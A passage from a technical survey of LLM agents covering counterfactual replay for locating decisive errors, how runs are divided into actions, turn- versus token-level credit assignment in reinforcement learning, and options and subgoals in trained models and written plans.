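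The problem arises because something outside the log affects the agent's choice. If the log contains everything the model saw, and the sampler's random numbers are independent of the hidden facts, the choice gives no further information about those facts. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) relies on this kind of independence. The average effect could then be estimated from logs with enough cases of both actions after the same history. But in long runs the same history hardly ever occurs twice, so the state usually still has to be restored.

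A snapshot can be incomplete even when all the copies restored from it agree with one another. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot with the same random seed always matched one another. But they differed from the original run's continuation in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the stream of random numbers. When the researchers restored that too, the copies matched the original run in all 24 states.

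This experiment shows that comparing restored copies with each other is not an adequate check. It doesn't show how much such errors would affect a language model's behaviour, because the agent was a fixed program and the final score was the same in every case. The mismatch matters less for estimating an average effect, which requires only that tool failures occur with the right probabilities, than for a strict counterfactual about one customer's refund, which requires the failures that actually occurred in that run.

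*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) points out that averaging over more replays cannot generally remove a systematic error in the replay. If the real payment system sometimes times out and its simulated version never does, every replay will omit the timeouts. Shah used simulated tools and left real tools with side effects out of scope, because replaying a real refund would pay the customer again.

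Pakhomov and Nijkamp also object that Shah proposes measuring how often a replay reproduces the original action but reports no figure. They want researchers to publish one before interpreting replay results. This seems reasonable, though exact replay may be impossible for models that run on a provider's servers, where small numerical differences can change the output.

### Where one step ends

Shah's conclusion that the decision, not the call, caused the wrongful refund depends on the log listing them as separate steps. Many agents write their reasoning and the tool call in one output. If the support agent does this, the decision and the call become one step, and redrawing it gives a wrongful refund 60% of the time. The latest-step rule then selects the output that contains the call, even though the model and the payment are the same.

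ReAct (2022), a widely used design in which a model alternates written thoughts with tool calls, counts thoughts as actions even though they don't affect the environment. In such a log, the thought "I should issue the refund" can be the decisive step. Liao and colleagues likewise allow a step to be an action, an observation, a piece of reasoning or a result. Accuracy at identifying the decisive step therefore isn't comparable between benchmarks that divide runs into steps differently.

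Listing thoughts separately lets an engineer find where the outcome became likely, but a safety filter may be able to act only on the calls. In the live version of *ReplayRCA*, a supervising model receives each irreversible call before it executes and may replace one of them. The call is the relevant unit for that supervisor, even if an earlier thought made the call almost certain.

When a message contains several calls, treating each call as a separate step can leave a failure with no decisive error. Suppose the agent requests wrongful refunds for two orders in one message, and the run counts as a success only if neither goes through. Correcting either call alone leaves the other refund in place, so neither call meets the Who&When definition of a decisive error. The message as a whole does meet it, because correcting both calls together makes the run succeed.

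The experimenter must also decide whether to keep or redraw the second call when the first one changes. Keeping it measures the effect of the first call alone but may produce a message the model would never write. Redrawing it allows the message to remain coherent, but the model must do so without seeing the first refund's result, because the agent originally wrote both calls before seeing either result.

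Some agents act by writing code. A single script might find every delayed order, calculate the compensation, issue the refunds and email the customers. The model writes the script, and the computer then runs all of it without calling the model again. The state between the third and fourth refunds could in principle be restored, but the model made no decision at that point that could be resampled.

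An experimenter can still replace the whole script, edit one line, or block a single refund while the script runs. Replacing the script tests what the model might otherwise have written. Editing the line that calculates the amount tests whether that line caused the overpayments, but it changes every refund the line produces, and the model might never write the edited version if sampled again. Blocking one refund shows how that payment affected one customer's account, but shows little about what the agent would have done instead.

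## Turns and tokens in training: dividing credit for a household task

A log divides a run into steps for its readers' convenience. Training might supply a less arbitrary division, because an algorithm that learns from reward has to assign credit for the outcome to some unit of the run. If that unit were always the same size, we would have a reason to call it the agent's action.

### A book under a lamp

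ALFWorld is a simulated household in which an agent types commands and reads short descriptions of what happens. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how its training method, also called VETTA, divides the credit for one successful run. The task was to look at a book under a desk lamp. The agent went to desk 1, picked up book 4 and used desklamp 1, and these three turns received credits of 1.494, 2.348 and 1.875.

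VETTA then adjusted the credit of individual words. In the command that picked up the book, "take" gained 0.180 and "from" lost 0.695. In the final command, "desklamp" and "1" gained 0.421 and 0.441, which raised their credit to 2.296 and 2.316.

All these numbers are based on estimates of advantage, the measure that Du and colleagues applied to steps of reasoning. For an action $a$ in a situation $s$, it is the expected gain over what the policy achieves there on average:

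$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the expected score when the agent chooses the next action using its own policy, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected score when the next action is $a$. In both cases the agent then follows its own policy.

Nobody reran the household task to get the three credits. A second network, called the critic, predicts the eventual reward from the text so far, and the algorithm compares its successive predictions. If $r_k$ is the reward at turn $k$ and $V_k$ is the prediction just before that turn, then with VETTA's settings

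$$\delta_k=r_k+0.95\,V_{k+1}-V_k,\qquad A_k=\delta_k+0.95^2A_{k+1}.$$

The agent receives a reward of 10 for success and no reward before the end. If the published credits are the unscaled results of these formulas, the critic's predictions were about 7.3 before the walk to the desk, 7.1 before the pickup and 8.1 before the lamp. The prediction fell after the walk, so $\delta_1$ is about $-0.6$. The walk has a positive credit only because the later turns went better than the critic predicted.

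The word-level numbers are even further from a measured effect. VETTA calculates a second advantage for each token, subtracts the average over the response, and adds the remainder to the turn's advantage:

$$A_{k,j}=A_k^{\text{turn}}+\alpha\left(A_{k,j}^{\text{tok}}-\overline{A_k^{\text{tok}}}\right)$$

Here $j$ is the token's position, and $\alpha$, which is 1 for ALFWorld, sets the size of the correction. The corrections average to zero over the whole response, including the agent's reasoning, so they leave the turn's average credit unchanged.

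Chen and colleagues show that when the reward comes at the end and the algorithm does not discount between tokens, the term in brackets is the critic's average prediction over the response minus its prediction just before token $j$. "From" lost credit because the critic's prediction just before that word was higher than its average. Chen and colleagues say that the corrections do not identify the effect of replacing a token, so they don't show what would have happened if the agent had written another word.

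### One network under two descriptions

Let $a$ be a turn made up of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_L$, written after the history $h$. In logarithms, the product of its tokens' probabilities becomes a sum:

$$\log\pi(a\mid h)=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log\pi(y_i\mid h,y_{<i}).$$

The same network is therefore both a policy over tokens and a policy over turns. Training changes the network's parameters $\theta$ by following the gradient of the log-probability, weighted by the advantage. As Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out, the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. A turn with advantage $A$ thus contributes

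$$A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid h)=\sum_{i=1}^{L}A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_i\mid h,y_{<i}).$$

A turn-level advantage is one number copied onto every token of the turn.

On average, separate token advantages push the network in the same direction as a single advantage for the whole turn, provided that the advantages are exact and the runs come from the current policy. Suppose the chance of success is 0.6 before the pickup command, 0.7 after its first word and 0.9 once it is complete. The first word then has an advantage of 0.1, the rest of the command has 0.2, and the turn has their sum, 0.3.

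Copying 0.3 onto both parts also gives each part the other's advantage, but these extra terms average to zero. The first word's 0.1 is already fixed when the agent writes the rest of the command. Because the probabilities of the possible continuations sum to one, multiplying the gradient of their log-probabilities by a fixed number adds nothing on average. When the agent writes the first word, the advantage of the rest is still unknown, but it averages to zero by definition. The two schemes therefore produce the same update on average and differ only in how noisy their updates are.

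### Baselines, noise and probability ratios

In practice the critic is imperfect, and its task depends on the unit. A token-level critic predicts the reward before every token. Consecutive predictions are usually one token apart, but between turns a whole block of text arrives from the environment. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Turn-PPO* that this mix of short and long gaps makes the critic less accurate, and they train it to make one prediction per turn instead.

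Ren and colleagues measured where a token-level critic's predictions changed in 2,048 runs from the training of one search agent. Differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variance in these predictions within a run.

The unit also determines how quickly credit fades as the algorithm works backwards from the outcome. Ren and colleagues multiply credit by 0.80 per turn, so it typically reaches back five turns. Within a turn, they multiply it by 0.95 per token, so it typically reaches back twenty tokens. If credit faded by 5% per token across the whole run, almost none would cross a turn of several hundred tokens.

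The last difference comes from reusing data. Algorithms often make several updates from one batch of runs, so the network comes to differ from the version that produced those runs. PPO, a widely used algorithm, divides the new probability of an output by its old probability and multiplies the advantage by this ratio. It also clips the ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. An output with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its ratio passes the upper limit.

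Suppose a command has 20 tokens and the new network makes each of them 2% more likely. Each token's ratio is then 1.02, and the whole command's ratio is $1.02^{20}\approx1.49$. If the command has a positive advantage, clipping per token keeps all 20 tokens in the update, while clipping per turn removes them all. Now suppose one token has a ratio of 1.5 and the other 19 have 0.98. The whole command's ratio is about 1.02, so clipping per turn keeps every token, while clipping per token removes the token that changed most.

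*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between the token ratio, which is biased but has low variance, and the full-sequence ratio, which is unbiased but has high variance. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), or GSPO, introduced a compromise, the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is 1.02 in the first example. Without this averaging, a few tokens could change the ratio sharply, and long and short responses would need different clipping ranges. However, the averaged ratio no longer corrects exactly for the change in the whole response's probability.

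The exact correction may not matter much. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a test on mathematics problems that removed GSPO's ratio from the update but kept the clipping, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. Ren and colleagues, however, found that ratios for complete turns helped. When they switched to token ratios and kept the same credit, all nine scores fell for both models. On BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark, the smaller model's score fell from 48.1% to 45.7%.

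### Methods from whole runs to single tokens

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several runs of the same task and measures how far each score lies from the group's average, in standard deviations. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, every token in a response gets the same value. If the agent finds the book and lights the lamp in three of eight runs, every token it wrote in those three gets about $+1.29$, including the tokens for any pointless trip to the kitchen. Every token it wrote in the other five gets about $-0.77$.

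*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) adds a comparison between single steps. Its method, GiGPO, finds steps where several runs reached the same state, such as standing at desk 1 with empty hands. It compares the rewards that followed the different commands given there, discounted for delay, and adds the result to the run's overall advantage. This approximates restoring a state and trying another action, without extra runs. The match is looser than the one Zhang requires because agents can reach the same desk with different histories in their prompts.

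When no state recurs, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states recurred during training, but a command line has far more possible states. Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, note that nearly every command-line observation can be unique. In their tests, GiGPO scored lower on seven of nine measures than GSPO, which gives the whole run one advantage.

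*How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents FACTOR, a method that sets each action's credit before dividing it among the action's tokens. FACTOR restores two intermediate states from a run, continues four times from each, and uses the results to train a critic. An action's credit is its reward plus the change in the critic's prediction, and the credits of all actions add up to the run's advantage. A copy of the model then recomputes the probability of each token in the action, this time given the environment's response. If the action's credit is positive, tokens that became more likely receive a larger share.

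The shares are never negative and average to one. If an action has a credit of 0.6, its three tokens might receive 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, but none could receive a negative credit. VETTA can give a token negative credit in this case if the token's correction is negative and larger in magnitude than the turn's advantage.

FACTOR also averages over the tokens of each action before it averages over actions, so a longer action doesn't count for more just because it has more tokens. With a single average over all tokens, a six-token action with a credit of 0.6 would contribute 3.6 to the total, while a three-token action with a credit of 1.0 would contribute 3.0.

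| Method | What gets its own credit | Unit for ratio and clipping |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Run | Token |
| GiGPO | Run, plus actions at repeated states | Action |
| Turn-PPO | Turn | Turn |
| Ren and colleagues' method | Turn, then token | Turn |
| VETTA | Turn, then token | Token |
| FACTOR | Action, then token | Token |

Papers can use different units for the same method. Feng and colleagues' equation for GiGPO uses one ratio for the whole action, but *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) writes the method with a ratio for each token.

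### What finer credit gains

The next table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. FACTOR's baseline, SERL, assigns different credit to different tokens but starts from one advantage for the whole run.

| Comparison | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO → GiGPO | 77.6% → 90.2% | 66.1% → 75.2% |
| GiGPO → VETTA | 90.2% → 95.5% | 75.2% → 76.0% |
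| SERL → FACTOR | 89.8% → 92.0% | 80.0% → 82.4% |

We can't rank the rows together because the test conditions differed. Chen and colleagues tested VETTA on ALFWorld's "seen" tasks and took GiGPO's scores from Feng and colleagues, while Ma and colleagues used unseen tasks. VETTA's reported variation comes from testing the same trained model three times, so it doesn't measure how much results would differ between training runs. FACTOR needed 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as SERL and 1.25 times as much time, but SERL still scored lower when Ma and colleagues gave it the same computing time.

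Assigning credit to actions accounts for most of FACTOR's gain. Without it, success fell by 2.1 points in ALFWorld, 1.9 in WebShop and 3.5 in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. Dividing each action's credit equally among its tokens reduced success by 1.6 points in WebShop and 2.1 in ScienceWorld but made almost no difference in ALFWorld.

The best balance in VETTA also depended on the task. When Chen and colleagues tripled the token corrections for a smaller model, success fell from 91.9% to 79.8% in ALFWorld but rose from 59.7% to 73.8% in WebShop. *ProCredit* (2026) found that crediting progress to the turn in which it occurred helped, but moving to token-level credit did not.

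Some agents do well without any of this. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) rewarded only the final outcome and raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in phone-style apps, by more than 50 points. It relied partly on large groups of runs. GRPO needs both a success and a failure in a group to have anything to compare. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, a group of eight runs contains both only 34% of the time, while a group of 32 does 81% of the time. More samples can make up for coarser credit, at least where runs take little compute.

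### From training on turns to acting in turns

The success of turn-level methods might suggest that these agents act in turns. The household changes only after a complete command, and Ren and colleagues found that the critic's predictions vary mostly between turns. Clipping per turn also keeps or drops each command as a whole, which could favour commands that the model produces as a unit.

But the unit that receives credit in training need not be the unit of action. GRPO gives one value to a whole run, yet an agent trained with it reads the result of each command before choosing the next, so it performs more than one action per run. VETTA and FACTOR assign credit at two levels, so equating the two units would give their agents two units of action at once. Algorithms can also train controllers inside a network, whose decisions need not match either tokens or turns.

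The critic's variance is also weaker evidence than it seems. Its prediction may jump between turns because a search returned a useful page. Such a jump reflects new information from the environment and doesn't show that the agent chose the query as a single unit.

Other results favour treating the command alone as the action, rather than the whole turn, which also includes reasoning. In tests before training, *Resolving Action Bottleneck* found that commands made up 3% to 15% of the tokens agents wrote, and the rest was reasoning. In a box-pushing puzzle, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the command tokens correlated at 0.54 with how much the reward varied between runs, while the correlation for reasoning tokens was close to zero. Giving reasoning tokens less weight in training raised PPO's final success rate in every environment tested, by as much as 65 points on small Sudoku puzzles.

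Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *GEAR* that even a single query can mix useful and harmful parts. Their method compares the model with a copy that has seen the correct answer. It starts a new segment where the two diverge sharply, often at words like "so" or "but", and ends it where the model becomes much less certain. It outperformed methods with fixed units on eight benchmarks. However, because the copy knows the answer, the boundaries may show where the agent went wrong rather than where it made a choice.

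A more basic objection is that a turn's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Two training methods could in principle produce the same network, which would behave the same way however its designers had assigned credit. Training on turns may still affect behaviour, but success rates can't reveal the effect, and *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that evaluation still centres on whether whole runs succeed.

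Replacing parts of a command gives more direct evidence. On a small set of ALFWorld actions with positive credit, Ma and colleagues replaced the tokens that FACTOR had given the largest shares of that credit. This reduced the reward by 13.7 points more than replacing the tokens with the smallest shares. The outcome therefore depended much more on some tokens than on others, even though the environment processed only the complete command.

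A researcher could test whether training on turns changes how an agent acts by training two copies of one model, one with turn credit and one with token credit, and then replacing the first word of a command while each copy is writing it. If the turn-trained copy more often completed the same command in different words, that would suggest it had chosen the command before writing it. The two copies would need to be equally predictable overall, because a copy that had become more predictable in general would also tend to return to its original command.

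## Plans and options: subgoals found inside a trained sequence model

The household agent needed three commands to look at the book under the lamp, but one could reasonably call them a single action. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, made this idea precise by defining options, courses of action that can last many steps.

### The parts of an option

An option has three parts. The initiation set contains the states in which the agent can start the option, the policy picks an action at each step, and the termination condition gives the probability of stopping in each state. For opening a door, the initiation set contains the states with a door present. Following the policy, the agent reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option ends when the door is open. Because the policy responds to each new state, the agent can grasp the knob again if its hand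 slips.

A single action is an option that always stops after one step. An agent can therefore choose between walking to the next room and taking one step to the left, and the same equation gives the value of either:

$$Q^\mu(s,o)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_1+\gamma r_2+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}r_k+\gamma^k V^\mu(s_k)\big]$$

Here the agent starts option $o$ in state $s$, receives the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_k$ and stops after $k$ steps in state $s_k$. Both $k$ and $s_k$ may be random. The policy $\mu$ then chooses the next option, and $V^\mu(s_k)$ is the expected return from that point on. The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards and applies once per step, so grouping four steps into one option doesn't reduce the discount on their rewards. When $k$ is always 1, the equation is the ordinary one for the value of an action.

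Options can make planning much faster. Sutton and colleagues placed an agent in a grid of four rooms and gave it options for walking to the doorways. When the goal was a doorway, two rounds of calculation produced an optimal route from every cell. With single steps, correct values spread by only one cell per round. The options did not make better routes possible, since the agent could always take the same steps one at a time.

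### Never starting and stopping halfway

Suppose an agent moves an online shop to a new server in four one-hour steps. It closes the shop, copies the records, connects the site to the new server and reopens. The shop loses $100 an hour during the move, and the new server later saves $300, so finishing the plan costs $100 overall.

| Alternative to finishing the plan | Result of the alternative | Gain from finishing instead |
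|---|---|---|
| Never start | $0 | −$100 |
| Stop before step three and leave the shop closed for eight more hours | −$1,000 | +$900 |
| Stop before step three and spend one hour reopening on the old server | −$300 | +$200 |

The agent should not have started the plan, but once it had closed the shop and copied the records, it was right to continue, because the remaining two steps cost $200 and save $300. Both judgments can be correct because their alternatives branch from the plan at different points. Never starting the plan replaces all four steps, while dropping it at step three keeps the first two and replaces the rest.

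The bottom two rows have the same branch point but different reference actions, and the gain from finishing differs by $700. The value of closing the shop depends on what the agent would do afterwards, as does the value of Professor Procrastinate's accepting the review.

### Interrupting an option

The simplest methods for planning with options treat each one as indivisible, so once the agent starts moving the shop, it must finish. Sutton and colleagues also let the agent reconsider at every step by comparing the value of continuing the current option, $Q^\mu(h,o)$, with the value of choosing again, $V^\mu(s)$, where $h$ is what has happened since the option began and $s$ is the current state. If choosing again is worth more, the agent may interrupt the option.

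They proved that interrupting in this way never lowers the expected return from any state, and raises it wherever the agent has some chance of reaching a point of interruption. If the agent interrupts once and then goes back to its old way of choosing, it gains the difference between the two values at that point and loses nothing elsewhere. The same argument applies to each later interruption.

In one example, an agent crosses a plane using options that each lead straight to a landmark. If it visits every landmark on its route, it reaches the goal in 600 steps. If it can interrupt an option and head for the next landmark early, it cuts the corners and needs 474. The best possible path takes 425 steps, so interruption removes 126 of the 175 unnecessary steps.

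The guarantee depends on correct values. An agent that overestimates the benefit of switching may abandon a good plan halfway. In the shop example, an agent with correct values would continue at step three, since continuing is worth $100 from there and reopening on the old server is worth −$100.

An agent might interrupt its current option at every step, so that no option lasts longer than one action. The options would still matter, because the agent uses their values to decide what to do. A plan can therefore influence behaviour even if the agent doesn't carry it out from beginning to end.

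### Which option is running

A branch in the middle of an option requires more than the state of the world. Sutton and colleagues point out that the options for picking up an object and putting it down may call for different actions in the same state. For example, a robot with its hand closed around a cup on a table lifts its arm if it is picking the cup up, but opens its hand if it is putting the cup down.

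Suppose the robot reaches this position equally often in each option. If we ignore the option and sample from the robot's overall behaviour, it opens its hand half the time. But a robot that was picking the cup up would have opened its hand only if it had switched options. So to resample its next action, we must restore the option as well as the position of the arm and the cup. Otherwise the samples mix alternatives within the current plan with the effects of switching to another one.

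Behaviour alone often doesn't identify the option an agent is following. In the four rooms, a step to the right may fit walking to either of two doorways. Sutton and colleagues use this overlap in learning. After each action, their method can update the values of all the options that would have chosen it, including options the agent has never selected. But the overlap also makes logs harder to interpret. An agent that has closed the shop and copied the records may be moving to a new server or only making a backup. If it then reopens the shop on the old server, it has either abandoned the move or completed the backup.

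### Subgoals in a frozen model

In most of these examples, the designers supplied the options. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, looked for something like options inside models that had only learned to predict the next step. They trained these models on records of what expert agents saw and did, without rewards or descriptions of the agents' goals.

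The first environment was a 7-by-7 grid with eight coloured cells and four walls. An agent had to visit the colours in a given order, and stepping on the wrong colour ended the episode. The tasks drew on four possible subgoals, each of which was two colours in a fixed order. Training tasks had three subgoals, but the final test had six. In the second environment, a simulated four-legged robot called an "ant" walked between four colours by controlling eight joints. Its training tasks had three colours. Its test had four and included a transition that never occurred in training.

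The grid model was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and the ant model was a recurrent network. After training them, Kobayashi and colleagues looked for the subgoal in their activations. In the grid model, a linear classifier identified it with about 30% accuracy in the early layers and about 50% from the middle of the network. Perfect accuracy is impossible because an agent's first few moves often fit several destinations.

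A classifier can find information that a model doesn't use, so the researchers also changed the activations. They trained a separate controller for each subgoal, which adjusts the activation vector $e$ halfway through the network:

$$e\leftarrow e+Ue$$

The matrix $U$ stays the same while the agent pursues one subgoal, and the rest of the model turns the adjusted activations into individual movements. When the researchers turned on the right controllers in the right order, the models completed the longer test tasks with a high success rate, without any change to their own weights.

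### A switch learned without labels

These first controllers relied on labels that said which subgoal the expert was pursuing. Kobayashi and colleagues then replaced the labels with a second network, the metacontroller, which has to work out both the controllers and when to change them. At each step, it proposes a new code $\tilde z_t$, and a switch $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 determines how much of the proposal to accept:

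$$z_t=\beta_t\tilde z_t+(1-\beta_t)z_{t-1}$$

If $\beta_t$ is 0, the old code stays, and if it is 1, the new code replaces it. Another part of the metacontroller turns the code into the matrix $U$. Training adjusts the metacontroller so that the frozen model better predicts the expert's actions, with a penalty on how much information the codes carry.

During this training, the part that proposes codes receives the whole run, including future steps, because the expert's destination may become clear only later. The switch uses only past information, so it can also operate in a new run.

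The switch stayed near 0 for most of a run and jumped to nearly 1 when the expert moved on to a new subgoal, even though the training objective neither directly rewarded rare switching nor specified where subgoals began. The code, frozen model and switch together resemble an option, since the code and model supply a policy and the switch supplies a termination condition.

The researchers also tested whether a code kept its meaning outside the run it came from. They took codes active when the ant reached the blue cell and inserted them at step 30 of other runs. The ant reached blue in 36% of these runs, compared with 23% without the code. With another code, the ant's success rate at going from one colour to a second that had never followed it in training rose from 10% to 24%. The codes affected where the ant went, but most attempts still failed. Kobayashi and colleagues note that they obtained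 the codes by noisy sampling from different layouts.

### Choosing subgoals by reinforcement learning

In the last stage, a new policy chooses the codes, using only the activations so far. Each code stays active until the switch signals a change, when the policy chooses again. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it completes the whole task and 0 otherwise. Kobayashi and colleagues call this internal reinforcement learning because the frozen model is part of the policy's environment and the policy acts on the model's activations.

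Ordinary reinforcement learning samples one movement at a time, as a language model samples one token at a time. The pretrained models could already walk to the colours, but randomly sampling individual movements completed the test task only about once in a million attempts. At that rate, a million attempts would have about a 37% chance of producing no successes.

Choosing subgoals makes the grid task easier because the search is much smaller. The task requires six choices from four subgoals. An agent that chose each one at random and always carried it out correctly would complete the task on average once in $4^6=4{,}096$ attempts, or about 244 times in a million. This is only an illustration, because the real controllers were imperfect.

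Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both environments. Four other methods failed to learn within a million episodes:

- An adapted version of GRPO trained the pretrained model on individual movements.
- CompILE, an earlier method, also learned subgoals from unlabelled demonstrations, but without using the activations of a pretrained model.
- One version of the metacontroller had to switch codes at every step.
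- Another version trained the metacontroller and the base model together.

The version that switched at every step began with a fairly high success rate. Changing the activations helped it find successes, but it could not learn from them. A grid run can last 100 steps, so training has to divide a single reward at the end among many codes, most of which made little difference. With one code per subgoal, it has to divide the reward among only about six.

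Joint training failed for a different reason. For most strengths of the information penalty, the metacontroller switched once at the start and then kept the same code for the whole run. Perhaps a base model that can still change learns to treat a single code as a description of the entire task. The same training objective can favour one code per subgoal or one code per run, depending on whether the base model is frozen. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that pretraining produces an internal representation that matches the subgoals, and that freezing the model preserves it.

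### Found in the model or added to it

These results support the view that a model trained to predict single steps can represent longer actions. A fairly simple change halfway through the network was enough to produce a whole sequence of movements towards a colour. The metacontroller also found the boundaries between subgoals without labels.

But the switch is part of the added network. Without that network, the base model reproduced familiar sequences and did not try new combinations of subgoals. Its activations contained an estimate of what the expert was trying to do, which is weaker than choosing a subgoal and committing to it. The experiments show that the model can be controlled at the level of subgoals, but they do not show whether the unmodified model makes decisions at that level.

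The setting was also favourable. Kobayashi and colleagues built the tasks out of subgoals, and the networks had only six to eight layers with 256 numbers in each activation vector. The metacontroller worked better with cleaner demonstrations. For the final comparison, they chose the metacontroller's settings, including the information penalty, by how well reinforcement learning performed on the test task. They tuned the other methods the same way, so the comparison was fair, but the choice of subgoals as the unit was not entirely independent of the reward. The researchers warn against reading too much into such a controlled setup.

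A log can also leave out the code. The policy keeps the same code for many steps, so if an experimenter restores only the observations and movements and then samples a new code, the ant may go to a different colour. In an ordinary transformer, the same text and weights produce the same activations, apart from small numerical differences, so restoring the exact text also restores any plan the model had formed from it.

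Some researchers have since looked for lasting internal states in language models. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) records a model's activations at the end of each sentence of its reasoning and describes them as switching among a small number of hidden states. Such a state should last for several sentences and help predict the activations that follow. It could correspond to a subgoal, or instead to a style of reasoning, such as checking earlier work.

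*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) studies a language model that learns to write a marker when it moves from reasoning in words to reasoning in activations. After reinforcement learning, the marker's probability peaked at 0.48, about a hundred times its probability at neighbouring positions. The model had therefore learned *when* to switch, as the metacontroller did. But the designers had provided the marker, which selects a way of reasoning instead of a subgoal.

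### Subgoals written as text

Another approach is to have a language model write its options down. In *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model begins each turn by writing KEEP or SWITCH. If it writes SWITCH, it writes a new subgoal, such as cleaning a cup, and otherwise it copies the old one. Then it writes a command for the environment. The subgoals can be any text, whereas earlier methods usually had a fixed set of options.

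Training gives separate credit to the switch, the subgoal and the command. The credit for the switch is

$$(y-\beta)\,(V_{\text{new}}-V_{\text{old}}),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model switched and 0 if it did not, and $\beta$ is the probability it gave to switching. $V_{\text{new}}$ and $V_{\text{old}}$ are a critic's estimates of the return from choosing a new subgoal and from continuing the old one. This is the same comparison that Sutton and colleagues use to decide whether to interrupt an option. If $\beta$ is 0.2 and the two estimates are 0.7 and 0.6, switching receives a credit of 0.08 and keeping the old subgoal receives −0.02.

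With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER succeeded in 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3% of WebShop tasks, 6.6 and 8.3 points above the best earlier method in Peng and colleagues' comparison.

However, writing a subgoal down doesn't ensure that it lasts. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, with HiPER. By the end of training, on 55% of turns in ALFWorld and 60% in WebShop, the model replaced a subgoal that had lasted only one turn. Most of these subgoals were little more than comments on the next command.

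The researchers then added a small penalty for replacing a subgoal after one turn and another for keeping one too long. The average subgoal now lasted 4.0 turns in ALFWorld and 2.9 in WebShop. Success at the best checkpoint rose from 83.3% to 91.4% in ALFWorld and from 61.4% to 69.3% in WebShop. The gains were larger for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, whose success in ALFWorld rose from 28.6% to 52.1%.

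Each result comes from only three training runs, and the 8.1-point gain in ALFWorld has a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 16.0. One of the runs without the penalties ended with almost no correctly formatted output, so longer subgoals may not explain the whole improvement. The penalties favour subgoals that last several turns, so their greater length partly reflects the researchers' choice. A subgoal also counts as new whenever the model writes SWITCH, even if the model has only reworded the old one.

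### How far a written plan governs later steps

Many agents write a complete plan before they begin. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had each of three language models write a plan, then gave it to a standard agent loop that used the same model but didn't enforce the plan. They checked whether the agent carried out every step they could score, in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. Depending on the model, it did so in 12% to 45% of runs on three benchmarks and in 42% to 68% on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks.

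In ALFWorld, Qwen3.6-35B followed 36.5% of plans with four or five steps but only 1.2% of those with eight to ten. Some decline is inevitable because a longer plan gives the agent more chances to depart from it. If the agent were equally likely to follow every step, the 36.5% rate would imply about an 80% chance per step, and the agent would follow about 13% of nine-step plans. The actual decline was much steeper, perhaps because the tasks with longer plans were also harder.

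Oota and colleagues also built programs that enforce different kinds of plans. These raised success from 48% to 92% in ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. But the most successful kind in ALFWorld tried several plans and kept the most promising result, so better adherence to a single plan may not explain the whole gain.

An agent can also deviate from a plan and still depend on it. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent with four language models. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. In other runs, they removed the plan, deleted or added a step, changed the order of the steps, or repeated the plan every five steps.

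Without a plan, the agents still followed parts of the standard procedure, which they had probably learned in training, but all four models solved fewer problems. DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan less closely than the other models, yet its success rate fell substantially without it. Devstral-small usually reproduced the bug before fixing it, even when the plan put reproduction after the fix. Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success rates of all four models.

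Replacing a plan's text is therefore different from replacing the course of action it describes. The text can help an agent even if the agent ignores some of its steps, and an agent may take the same steps without the text. Liu and colleagues also found that deleting the step for reproducing the bug could do more harm than deleting the whole plan. DeepSeek-R1 is a poor test of this, though, because without that step it often misformatted tool calls, which ended the run before it could solve the problem.

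*Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) measured how much a plan changes a model's later activations. Mehta and Datta had Llama-3.1-70B write a plan in ALFWorld and recorded its activations before each later action. They then replayed the same actions and observations with the request for a plan and the model's reply removed. The average difference between the two sets of activations, on a scale where 0 means they point in the same direction, was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second.

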